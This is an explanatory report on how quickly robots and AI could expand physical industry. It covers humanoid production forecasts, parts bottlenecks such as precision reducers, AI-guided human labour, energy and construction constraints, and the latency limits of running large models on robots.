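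Binder's method fixes some weaknesses of the simpler estimate by subtracting wear and including mines and power stations. But it assumes the production methods of 2017, which American firms designed around human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* lets those methods change, for example by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and estimates four to eight months.

### What manufacturers could build by 2030

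A national average can hide a shortage of one small part. Denain and Rivière (2026) look for such shortages in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* by counting factories and components. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. They are therefore estimating how far industry could get before the loop Davidson and Hadshar describe has much effect.

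| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière do not trust the trend because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If the trend continued, the world would make 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection they call much more speculative than their projections for the other types of robot.

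They therefore look at what happened when governments suddenly needed far more of a complex product. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in tank production sped up somewhat less. In the cases they consider most comparable, growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Some cases fall outside that range. American synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine raised the growth of small piloted drone production only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year.

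For humanoids, they suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world makes 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. The wartime range would raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at the faster rate, the world would make about 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, close to the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière report.

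Building factories would delay the start of production. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for an urgent project in China. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting an old car plant can take six to ten months. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. About 40,000 people could build those plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Hiring so few people should not be the main difficulty.

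Precision reducers are harder to get. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's typical design, six are planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips. The world makes about 3 million of these a year:

3 million ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

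This limit is about 30 times 2025 output, but reaching it would require robot makers to get every planetary reducer in the world. Other parts run out at higher volumes.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1.0 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
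| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The table also shows the weakness of Todd's calculation by weight. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times as many as suppliers now make, and car factories cannot make them just by saving steel. Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips, because they need precision of micrometres instead of nanometres and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think urgent demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

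More dexterous robots would use up the supply of reducers sooner. The latest version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers chose similar hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Robots that wire buildings might need such hands, though warehouse robots may not.

Given these limits, Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time, but think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because much of 2028 would be spent building capacity.

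Their result partly supports the short-lag view. Humanoid output would have to double every 6 to 12 months to rise from 200,000 a year to between 1.5 and 10 million in three years. That is at least as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, and it would have to happen without help from robots. Humanoid makers could grow this quickly because they would start small and draw on a much larger supply of steel, motors and labour. The total stock of industrial machinery could not, because it is already large relative to that supply.

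Even in the plausible case, there would be few robots at first. If output grew smoothly, the world would make roughly 2 to 8 million humanoids in those three years, while the United States alone has over 20 million people in production, construction and repair jobs. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year (slightly more than the world's output of cars) between 2034 and early 2037, six to nine years after the surge in demand. Robots that helped build factories and parts could shorten this period, mainly after the first few waves of production.

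### Production since the study

Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly in 2026, although estimates differ. Research firms' estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 robots (Omdia, cited in Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*) to over 18,000 (IDC, 2026). For the first half of 2026, *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) puts worldwide shipments at over 22,000, but the head of a Chinese industry body put China's alone above 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The larger figure may include smaller or cheaper models.

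The newest figures are in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025, and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The third-quarter rate equals 64,000 a year and would have to double about every ten months to reach the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. Their assumption looks reasonable, and slightly cautious if growth continues at its 2026 pace.

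These sales are not yet the surge in demand that the scenario needs. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth, while humanoids in manufacturing and warehouses were still mostly proofs of concept. In the first half of the year, manufacturing took 13% of shipments, or about 2,900 robots worldwide. IDC expects that, without a leap in skill, shipments will reach a little over 510,000 in 2030. That is about a third of the lower end of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand.

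Simple robots can go into mass production quickly. PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That pace equals 130,000 a year, but these robots are consumer products that cost about $3,000 each.

Tesla offers a better test of Todd's idea that car factories could switch to making robots. It removed its Model S and Model X production lines in Fremont, California, in 46 days and has installed most of a line to build up to a million Optimus robots a year, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), from the technology site iXBT. The first robots came off the line in October 2026, but about 10,000 parts and production details still need work. *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes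 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), from ETV Bharat, describes reliability as a major hurdle because the robots must work for long periods without frequent repairs.

Clearing the car plant evidently took Tesla less time than scaling up production will. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* reports that the company has not disclosed how many it has made, that the hand is still the hardest part to get right, and that outside customers will have to wait until about the end of 2027. Tesla also depends on rare-earth magnets from China, which limits supply. If Optimus needs as many planetary reducers per robot as Denain and Rivière's design, Tesla's target alone would require twice the current world output of these parts.

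### When the clock starts

All these calculations start when AI can control robots well enough to replace workers. Davidson and Hadshar assume such control, Todd makes it a condition of his forecast, and Denain and Rivière suppose that robots make a large leap. Their estimates therefore leave out how long AI will take to reach that point.

Binder expects the lag to be short. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He also thinks the machines are good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work.

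The remote manipulators are good evidence about hardware, at least for tasks that people have done with them. The argument about skill depends more on what counts as a remote job. If steering a robot from a distance counts, then an AI that can do every remote job can steer robots by definition. But an AI could write software, run a company's accounts and design a bridge years before it could guide a gripper into a crowded wall cavity. Binder's argument supports a shorter wait only from the point when AI can do every remote job, and AI might transform most offices long before then.

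Some physical tasks may also remain beyond robots for a while. Binder replies that people freed from the other tasks could do them. If one task in 20 still needed a human, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. This works best where the remaining tasks are easy to learn, such as loading parts into a machine. A shortage of electricians would last longer, because an accountant who lost her job to AI could not start wiring a substation the next day, even with good guidance.

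Even robots that work well can spread slowly. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well six years ago. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. The contributor suspects that the robots needed people to maintain them and more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, and that profit margins were thin. Denain and Rivière's scenario starts with nearly unlimited demand and capital, but a robot that can do the job would not create either if it earned little for its owner.

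## The case that something other than robots is the main constraint

People already do the physical work that robots cannot, such as pulling cable. If AI could make those people several times as productive, it could transform manufacturing, energy and construction without better robots. A more pessimistic argument is that permits, grid connections and scarce equipment would delay new factories and power plants even if capable robots were plentiful.

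### A tenfold gain from people

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour (people doing physical work that AI plans and guides in real time) to come before fully automated factories, because it requires better AI but not better robots. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI system would monitor and advise each worker, look for improvements to the whole process, and rearrange the schedule when a crew fell behind. On a solar farm, it might guide a new worker through fitting an unfamiliar connector while sending an idle crew to the next row of panels.

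They estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The factor for better workers comes from research on how much people in the same job differ in output. Davidson and Hadshar cite a study of mostly manual jobs, which implies that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. If performance follows a bell curve, about one worker in 700 is that good. Davidson and Hadshar round up because AI might take people beyond today's best.

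Guidance can bring everyone to that level only if the best workers are better because of what they know. Some of the gap surely comes from strength, practice and steady hands, which spoken advice can't supply. But a reader of the LessWrong version objected that a bell curve may badly understate how good the best workers are. Elsewhere in their note, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which a worker three standard deviations up is 25 times as productive as the median, though a gap that wide seems more likely in sales or programming than in pipefitting.

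By Erdil's test, AI will be late to master jobs in which the median worker performs about as well as the best. Raising the median worker to the best worker's level through guidance would gain little in such jobs, so AI-directed labour may add least in the jobs that robots take over last.

The factor of 3 for better-run firms is also near the top of its range. Three papers on differences between firms imply that a gain of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its old machines. Even so, the first two factors probably overlap, since well-run firms tend to attract good workers. Better management also cannot triple a firm's output if its furnaces and presses already run at full speed.

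Davidson and Hadshar make a similar allowance when they estimate how fast AI-run factories could multiply. They consider the combined sixfold gain from better workers and better firms too aggressive, because new factories take time to build, so they use a factor of two to four instead. Doubling the number of workers as well would bring the total gain to four- to eightfold.

The number of manual workers could in principle double. Manual occupations employ one in eight workers, so about one in seven people in other jobs would have to switch. They would do so mainly if AI had already automated their desk jobs or if manual wages rose a great deal, so this part of the gain depends on cognitive automation being well advanced. Many of the new workers would also need training.

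If the workforce still doubles, the lowest and highest research estimates for the first two factors imply that output would grow to about 5 to 14 times its current level. Without the extra workers, it would grow to about 3 to 7 times. Even tripling what factories and builders produce would be an enormous change, so this argument does not depend on the full tenfold gain.

But the gain comes only once. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings. After that, people cannot work much more efficiently, and further growth in physical labour has to come from machines. AI-directed labour could therefore delay the point at which a lack of robots limits growth, perhaps by several years, but it would not remove that limit.

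### What guidance has achieved so far

The measured gains are much smaller. Several come from studies of augmented reality (AR), in which glasses or a projector lay instructions over what the worker sees. AR is cruder than the help Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, but these studies test whether step-by-step guidance makes manual workers faster.

The largest gain comes from *Seeing the Bigger Picture?*, a field experiment at a German manufacturer. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, 50 employees assembled a product for the first time, some using smart glasses and the others paper instructions. The group with glasses took 43.8% less time, or made about 1.8 times as many products per hour. That is close to the factor of 2 for better workers, but these workers were doing an unfamiliar task.

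Both groups then worked without the glasses. The people who had worn them had not fully absorbed the task, according to Technical University of Munich's *Employees with AR glasses work faster but do not fully internalize tasks*. Assembly Magazine adds that they were less able to suggest process improvements. A firm that relied on guidance could end up with workers who always need it, and would have to get more of its improvements from AI.

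Experienced workers may gain nothing from augmented reality (AR) guidance. In *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations*, 50 technical apprentices who regularly did similar repairs worked faster from paper than with AR. They found the task fairly easy and the extra guidance a hindrance. The benefit also depends on how difficult the task is. In *A Neurophysiological Evaluation of Cognitive Load during Augmented Reality Interactions*, AR cut training time on a demanding maintenance task by 15%, from 28.8 minutes to 24.5, but made almost no difference on an easier one.

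These results fit the third factor in the tenfold estimate better than they fit the first. Guidance seems to help a former accountant who is new to electrical work more than it helps an experienced electrician.

Research on AI guidance supports this too. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* examines an AI app that suggested routes where taxi drivers were likely to find customers. The app made only less-skilled drivers more productive, narrowing their gap with skilled drivers by 14%. It cut average search time by about 5%, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025). Davidson and Hadshar, by contrast, assume that AI closes the whole gap between average and top workers. If it closed 14% of the gap between an average worker and one twice as productive, output per worker would rise by 14%, not 100%. The app gave only one kind of advice, so better AI should help more.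 But many less-skilled drivers did not use the app even though it could have helped them.

AI agents can already guide people through at least simple repairs. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), 19 of 20 participants followed an agent's instructions to complete a physical repair that involved attaching crocodile clips. This success rate does not show how much faster people make repairs with an agent than with a printed manual.

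Watching someone work and speaking up at the right moment is harder. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve set-ups of real-time AI assistants on 400 videos of everyday life. The assistant had to help at some point in 290 of them, for example by warning of a hazard, and stay silent in the other 110. The best set-up handled only 13 of the 290 completely correctly. Reminding the assistants of their task helped them catch up to 17 percentage points more of the moments that called for help, but also added about 4.6 unwanted remarks for every minute in which they should have been silent, enough that an electrician would soon switch them off. Factory work is more repetitive than everyday life and may be easier to follow, but the constant guidance that Davidson and Hadshar describe needs better AI than these assistants.

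For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) asked American workers in a national survey how much longer their work would have taken without generative AI. In the second quarter of 2026, construction and extraction workers reported savings equal to 1.27% of their hours, the same as in late 2024. The savings were 1.56% for production workers and 1.50% for installation, maintenance and repair workers. Savings across all jobs rose from 1.41% to 2.17% over the same period, so manual workers are falling behind.

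Manual workers use AI in ways that suit their jobs. PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* reports a Google study in which they used AI with images and video at twice the average rate, often to diagnose faults. So far this has saved them little time. Self-reported savings are imprecise, and people who ask a chatbot about a broken pump are not yet working under AI direction. Still, if a country were on its way to a tenfold gain, savings would at some point rise far above 2%, and the trend for construction shows no sign of this yet.

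### Manufacturing: what is left for better hands

Rivière and Denain report the view that specialized machines already do most repetitive factory work. In a drug factory, for instance, a simple robot moves vials between two fixed positions all day. If that view is right, AI could improve manufacturing through design, planning and quality control without more dexterous robots.

Employment figures count against the strongest version of this view, which is that hardly any manual work remains. American employers still need millions of production workers. Many of them watch machines or inspect parts, but others assemble, pack and load by hand.

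Small firms are a further reason for doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a custom robot cell costs $500,000 and lasts five years, and that a worker can assemble the part it makes for $2:

large factory: $500,000 ÷ 5 million parts = $0.10 a part

small factory: $500,000 ÷ 50,000 parts = $10 a part

The large factory buys the cell, but the small one keeps the worker. If a $100,000 general-purpose robot could switch between ten such products and make 50,000 of each over its life, it would cost $0.20 a part, and the small factory would buy it. The saving depends on the robot switching products without an engineer to set up each one, because paying for that work would bring back much of the original cost.

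Binder adds that factories need dexterity today partly because engineers designed their processes for people with hands. A robot with a screwdriver built into its arm does not need to hold one. This weakens the case for humanlike hands, but it also means we can't infer from the number of dexterous jobs today how much robots might eventually change. Rivière and Denain likewise warn that it is hard to predict what much more capable robots would make possible.

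The argument about narrow automation also conflicts with the tenfold estimate. Where machines set the pace, a worker who moves twice as fast mostly spends more time waiting for the next part. The more automated a factory already is, the less AI-directed labour can add, and the more any large gain depends on better processes or new equipment.

### Energy: permits, connections and equipment

New power plants depend on several steps that developers don't control. The grid operator must study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra electricity, and developers may have to wait in line for that study. If the grid needs upgrades, someone then has to build them. Local and national authorities must also grant permits, sometimes after public hearings or court cases.

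AI could shorten the calculations in a grid study and help prepare permit applications, but robots would do little for either. Robots might help indirectly, for example by making it cheap to bury a power line that neighbours object to, but the length of a hearing depends on the law and the objectors.

Equipment is also scarce. In *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs Alternatives paper that reports waiting times well above historical norms for substations, high-voltage cables and steel. Goldman projects that American data centres will be 45 gigawatts short of power by 2028. It also argues that power, grid equipment, cooling and related services account for all of AI's physical bottlenecks but only about 10% of its profits. There is reason for some caution about these forecasts, because Goldman manages investments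 and the paper encourages investors to put money into such businesses.

In Binder's model, electricity generation initially takes four years to double, even when the economy has as many robot workers as it can build. He attributes this pace to the industry's present size and the capital needed to expand it. This supports the view that labour is not the only limit on energy, although generation in the model would grow even more slowly without robots.

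Binder thinks regulation would slow such growth without stopping it, since factories could move to another state or country. This argument is more convincing for factories than for energy and housing. A transmission line has to cross the land between the power plant and the city, and housing has to be built where people need it. He also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AI will match human workers. But those few years may be most of the time by which physical industries lag behind cognitive AI.

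### Construction: sites, firms and rules

Construction productivity has barely grown in decades, according to Rivière and Denain. People attribute this to a combination of varied building sites, many small firms, and permits and building codes that differ from place to place. Each of these explanations has different implications for robots.

If variety is the main cause, robotics really is a bottleneck. Manufacturers became more productive by bringing identical parts to fixed machines, which builders cannot do on a muddy slope. Robots that adapted to each site would remove that disadvantage. Prefabrication is a partial alternative because it moves some of the work into a factory, where simple machines can do it.

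Firm size is another obstacle. A contractor with eight employees may lack both the money for a robot and enough similar jobs to keep it busy. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Lichtenberg that many of the problems with training skilled workers are in small companies that cannot fund it. The same companies would struggle to buy robots, though they could rent them. Having workers follow AI instructions on a phone might suit them better, because a phone costs far less than a robot.

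Getting permits and meeting building codes would take time with any technology. Factory building offers a rough comparison, since urgently needed plants go up much faster in China than in most Western countries. Western builders can buy the same excavators and cranes, so better machines cannot explain most of the difference. Rules and project management probably explain part of it, but physical labour may too, if Chinese firms can more easily put several thousand workers on a site day and night.

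### A shortage of electricians is a shortage of physical labour

People who argue that something other than robots limits AI often cite figures about workers. Goldman estimates that the United States will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, including 207,000 in transmission and distribution jobs that take three to four years of training. The property firm JLL warns that as many as 2.1 million skilled-trade jobs could be unfilled by then, and five tradespeople retire for every two who start.

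Some of these numbers overstate the gap. Employers advertised nearly 600,000 skilled-trade jobs last year, while only about 150,000 people entered the trades through apprenticeships, but many of those ads were to replace workers who had moved to another employer. Even so, Ford has had trouble finding tradespeople to convert its car-battery plants in Kentucky and Michigan to make batteries for energy storage.

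The main difficulty for the view that robots are not the constraint is that a shortage of electricians is a shortage of physical labour, and robots that could wire a substation would fill it. Goldman's figures therefore support the claim that robotics is the bottleneck at least as well as they support the opposite.

Defenders of the view can reply that people will fill the jobs first. That would take about 170,000 new power and grid workers a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, about one and a half times the pace at which all construction firms added jobs in 2026. AI guidance could shorten the training, since it seems to help beginners most. But a mistake on a high-voltage line can kill, so employers and regulators will be slow to let a beginner with a headset replace someone with four years' experience. Laws that require a licence would also have to change.

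If each robot could do one person's job, 760,000 would close this gap. That is only about half a year's output at the low end of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. But robots do not yet have the skill to do the work. If they acquire it soon, the labour shortage will look in hindsight like a robotics problem. Otherwise, training and guiding people will matter more, and the long wait for grid connections will give employers some time to do it.

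### The timeline of a solar farm

How much robots could speed up a project depends on which steps must wait for others. The table splits the development of a large solar farm into stages. The durations are round assumptions chosen to show how the stages interact, not averages for real projects.

| Stage | Assumed time | Can start after | Could robots shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding land and designing the farm | 6 months | the proposal | hardly |
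| Grid study and connection agreement | 30 months | design | no |
| Permits | 18 months | design | no |
| Upgrading power lines and substations | 24 months | agreement and permits | yes |
| Making and delivering the main transformer | 18 months | agreement and permits | yes, in the transformer factory |
| Building the farm | 12 months | agreement and permits | yes |
| Testing and connection | 2 months | all of the above | slightly |

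Where stages run side by side, only the longest affects the total:

6 + 30 + 24 + 2 = 62 months

If robots halved the time needed to build the farm itself, the total would stay at 62 months, because the finished farm would still have to wait for crews to upgrade the grid. If robots also halved the time for grid upgrades, the total would fall to 56 months, with the transformer now causing the delay. If robots in the transformer factory halved that wait too, the total would fall to 50 months.

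AI could achieve the same 50 months without robots by cutting the grid study from 30 months to 10. Permits would then be the slowest step before construction. Combining the faster study with all the robots would cut the total to 38 months, including 18 spent waiting for permits. In this example, robots help most on the grid and in equipment factories rather than at the solar farm. For a gas plant, the slow delivery might be the turbine instead of the transformer, and robots could again help in turbine factories.

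A timeline for one farm can still understate what robots would add. A country with enough approved projects could open new solar farms every month, even if each had waited three years for approval. How many it opened each year would then depend on crews and equipment, as with the hypothetical firm that has permits for 12 farms but crews for only 6. Faster approvals would let the first of the extra farms open sooner, while more workers or robots would let builders complete more farms each year.

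## Why current models struggle to control robots in real time

The forecasts of rapid robot production assume that AI can control robots well. Large models cannot do this yet, partly because they respond too slowly. A half-second delay is only a minor annoyance in a chatbot, but a robot that reacts that late to a slipping paint tin will drop it. Better chips and software can shorten the delay, but they help less with missing touch sensors, slippery or floppy materials, and small mistakes that add up over a long job.

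### From camera image to motor command

Physical Intelligence, which Levine co-founded, develops VLAs called π0 and π0.5. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports how long each stage took as π0.5 controlled two-armed robots, some fixed in place and some on a mobile base.

The robot's own computer shrinks the camera images and sends them by cable to a workstation with a powerful desktop graphics card. There, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters encodes the images and the instruction. A smaller network of 300 million parameters starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into an action chunk, a list of 50 future actions. The robot's controller uses one action every 20 milliseconds, a control frequency of 50 Hz.

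| Stage | Mobile robot | Fixed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the images | 11 ms | 1 ms |
| Network | 21 ms | 7 ms |
| Model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Other | 10 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 139 ms | 109 ms |

The mobile robot needs almost seven commands in the time it takes to receive new actions. The true delay is slightly longer, because these figures leave out the time the camera takes to capture an image. Larger policies are slower. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took at least 321 ms on a data-centre chip even after researchers optimised it for speed.

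### Why balance and contact need faster corrections

A humanoid standing upright behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. The further it leans, the faster it falls, so a small lean grows exponentially:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × e^(t ÷ 0.32)

When a robot's weight is one metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean grows about 2.7-fold every 0.32 seconds (the square root of height divided by gravity). A lean of 1 degree grows to 1.5 degrees in 139 ms. After 0.7 seconds it reaches about 9 degrees, and the robot probably has to take a step or fall.

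People can control their movements with fairly slow nerves. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that human bodies are springy and can almost walk without much control from the brain. Today's humanoids are stiff and stay up because powerful motors push back against every wobble, so they need more frequent corrections than a springy machine would.

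Contact with hard objects leaves even less time. Suppose an arm moves into a steel plate at 50 millimetres a second, and the force between them grows by 20 newtons for every millimetre the arm tries to go further:

50 mm/s × 20 N/mm = 1,000 N/s, or 1 newton per millisecond

A controller that reacts within 1 ms limits the force to 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. One that reacts after 139 ms lets the force reach 139 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, which could easily crush a connector.

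Humanoids therefore have separate motion-control models. These send commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second, according to ameliakmichael, who writes about AI on Substack. Frontier models are far too slow for this.

### Acting on an old image

A part on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre a second travels 7 centimetres in 139 ms, so a gripper that closes where the last image showed the part will miss it. A policy can learn to aim ahead if the belt runs steadily, but it cannot predict that someone will bump a hanging cable just after the camera takes the image.

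Acting on old images does little harm if nothing moves. A robot that bolts a panel to a fixed frame can stop, wait for the model and continue. Black and colleagues consider pausing a reasonable default for arms that hold their position between commands, and many earlier systems worked this way. Much of the work on a solar farm could probably be done with such pauses, but steadying a panel in a gust of wind could not.

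### How large a model a robot can run

A larger model might understand the work better, but the robot has to run it quickly enough. The limit is often memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. Suppose that a model reads all its weights once for every command and that each weight takes 8 bits, or one byte:

7 billion bytes × 50 a second = 350 GB/s

1 trillion bytes × 50 a second = 50 TB/s

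NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids and other robots, can read 273 GB/s from memory. Rubin, the company's newest data-centre chip, can read up to 22 TB/s, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. The table shows how many times a second each chip could read the weights of three models. The last model is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its weights at a time, here an assumed 30 billion of a trillion.

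| Model, at 8 bits per weight | Needed for 50 Hz | Passes a second, Jetson Thor | Passes a second, Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 350 GB/s | 39 | 3,100 |
| 1 trillion weights | 50 TB/s | 0.27 | 22 |
| 1 trillion weights, 30 billion in use | 1.5 TB/s | 9 | 730 |

Thor can't quite run the 7-billion-parameter model at 50 Hz. If developers compressed each weight to 4 bits, the model would need only 175 GB/s of memory bandwidth and could run fast enough, though it might lose some accuracy. The dense trillion-parameter model would take almost four seconds per pass.

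A sparse model still has to keep all its weights in memory. A trillion weights take up 1,000 GB, while Thor has 128 GB and a Rubin chip has 288 GB. Four Rubin chips could hold the model and together read up to 88 TB/s, enough in principle to run even the dense version at 50 Hz. But they would need more power than a robot can supply. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so four would need about 10 kilowatts, compared with at most 130 watts for Thor.

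Sparse models also gain less speed in practice than their number of active weights suggests. On Thor, NVIDIA measured 79 tokens (pieces of text) a second for Qwen3-32B, which uses all its 32 billion weights, and 226 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The sparse model uses about a tenth as many weights but was only 2.9 times as fast. One likely reason is that the test handled up to eight requests at once, and different requests use different weights, so the chip had to read more of the model. A single robot handling one request at a time might see a larger gain.

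These calculations give only the minimum time per pass. At 16 bits per weight, Thor could read the 3 billion weights of π0's vision-language model in 22 ms. Yet a much more powerful graphics card took 46 ms just to encode the input, because processing images requires a lot of arithmetic as well as memory access. A model that generates actions token by token is even slower because it needs a separate pass for each token.

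The memory bandwidth of robot chips is also improving more slowly than their computing power. Thor offers up to 7.5 times the AI computing power of its predecessor, AGX Orin, partly through lower-precision arithmetic. But its memory bandwidth is only a third higher than the 204.8 GB/s that NVIDIA's *Back to School* lists for Orin. If this continues, frontier models will for some time remain too large to run on a robot at high speed, even as the chips' advertised performance rises quickly.

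### A slow planner with a fast controller

One remedy is to split the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one. *Helix*, a VLA that Figure built for its own humanoid robots, uses a 7-billion-parameter model to interpret images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second and condense the relevant information into a single list of numbers. An 80-million-parameter policy combines that list with the latest camera images and sends commands to the upper body 200 times a second, or about 25 commands for each update from the large model.

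At 8 bits per weight, this needs far less bandwidth than running the large model for every command:

large model: 7 GB × 8 a second = 56 GB/s

small policy: 0.08 GB × 200 a second = 16 GB/s

Each model runs on its own low-power chip inside the robot. The large model's output is always slightly out of date, so Figure built the same lag into the training data. This taught the small policy to combine slightly old instructions with new images.

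Its 2026 successor adds a faster layer for the whole body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network of just 10 million parameters that handles balance and coordination at 1,000 Hz. It uses joint positions and the body's motion, but no images, so it can correct a stumble without waiting for a camera image. Figure trained it on over 1,000 hours of human movement and in simulation, and reports that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The 200 Hz policy now controls the legs as well as the arms and hands, while the large model chooses the next part of the task.

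The drawback of this design is that the part that reacts quickly has to be small and, as Black and colleagues note, needs its own training method. If a cable snags in an unfamiliar way, this small policy may not recognise the problem, and the large model's output arrives a tenth of a second or more later. That is soon enough for many tasks, but a brittle part could break before then.

Today's robot policies mostly use small vision-language models, and ameliakmichael argues that these already identify objects and follow instructions well enough, so a better frontier model does not automatically produce a better robot. With two-level control, however, a frontier model could make the high-level decisions and leave movement to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The start-up Waddle Labs lets AI agents write control code or call smaller VLAs, though how well this works is unclear. Google DeepMind's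 *Gemini Robotics 2* combines a model that plans tasks in several steps with a VLA that carries them out, and includes a smaller VLA that runs on the robot.

### Planning several movements at once

A slow model can control a fast robot without a second policy if it plans actions in chunks. In the tests of π0.5, the standard method was to carry out 25 of the 50 planned actions, or half a second of movement, before computing a new chunk. A 7-billion-parameter model that runs twice a second needs 14 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 350 GB/s if it runs 50 times a second. Chunks also make the robot more consistent. If there are two good ways around an obstacle, the robot follows one for a while instead of wavering between them.

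The robot pays for this with slower reactions. While it works through a chunk, it ignores whatever the camera sees. In the basic version it also stands still while the model computes the next chunk, which takes about 90 ms. Suppose that a part slips just after the camera takes an image. The model spends 90 ms on that image, the robot carries out half a second of actions, and the model needs another 90 ms for the next image:

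90 + 500 + 90 = 680 ms

Shorter chunks would reduce the wait, but the robot would stop more often and might switch between different plans. The pauses waste time and also change how the arm moves, so the robot may end up in positions that never occurred in its training data.

### Running the model while the robot moves

A robot can avoid pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. Black and colleagues describe a robot whose current chunk takes its arm over an obstacle while the new chunk goes under it. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already rising, and switching would jerk it downwards. Averaging the two chunks would make the change gentler but could send the arm into the obstacle.

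Real-time chunking makes each new plan, or chunk of actions, continue the old one. If computing a chunk takes six control intervals, the robot will carry out six more of the old actions in the meantime. The method fixes those six and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. The remaining old actions also influence the new plan, but less the further ahead they lie. The method works with existing models of the same type as π0.5 without retraining. The delay cannot exceed half a chunk, which for π0.5 is half a second.

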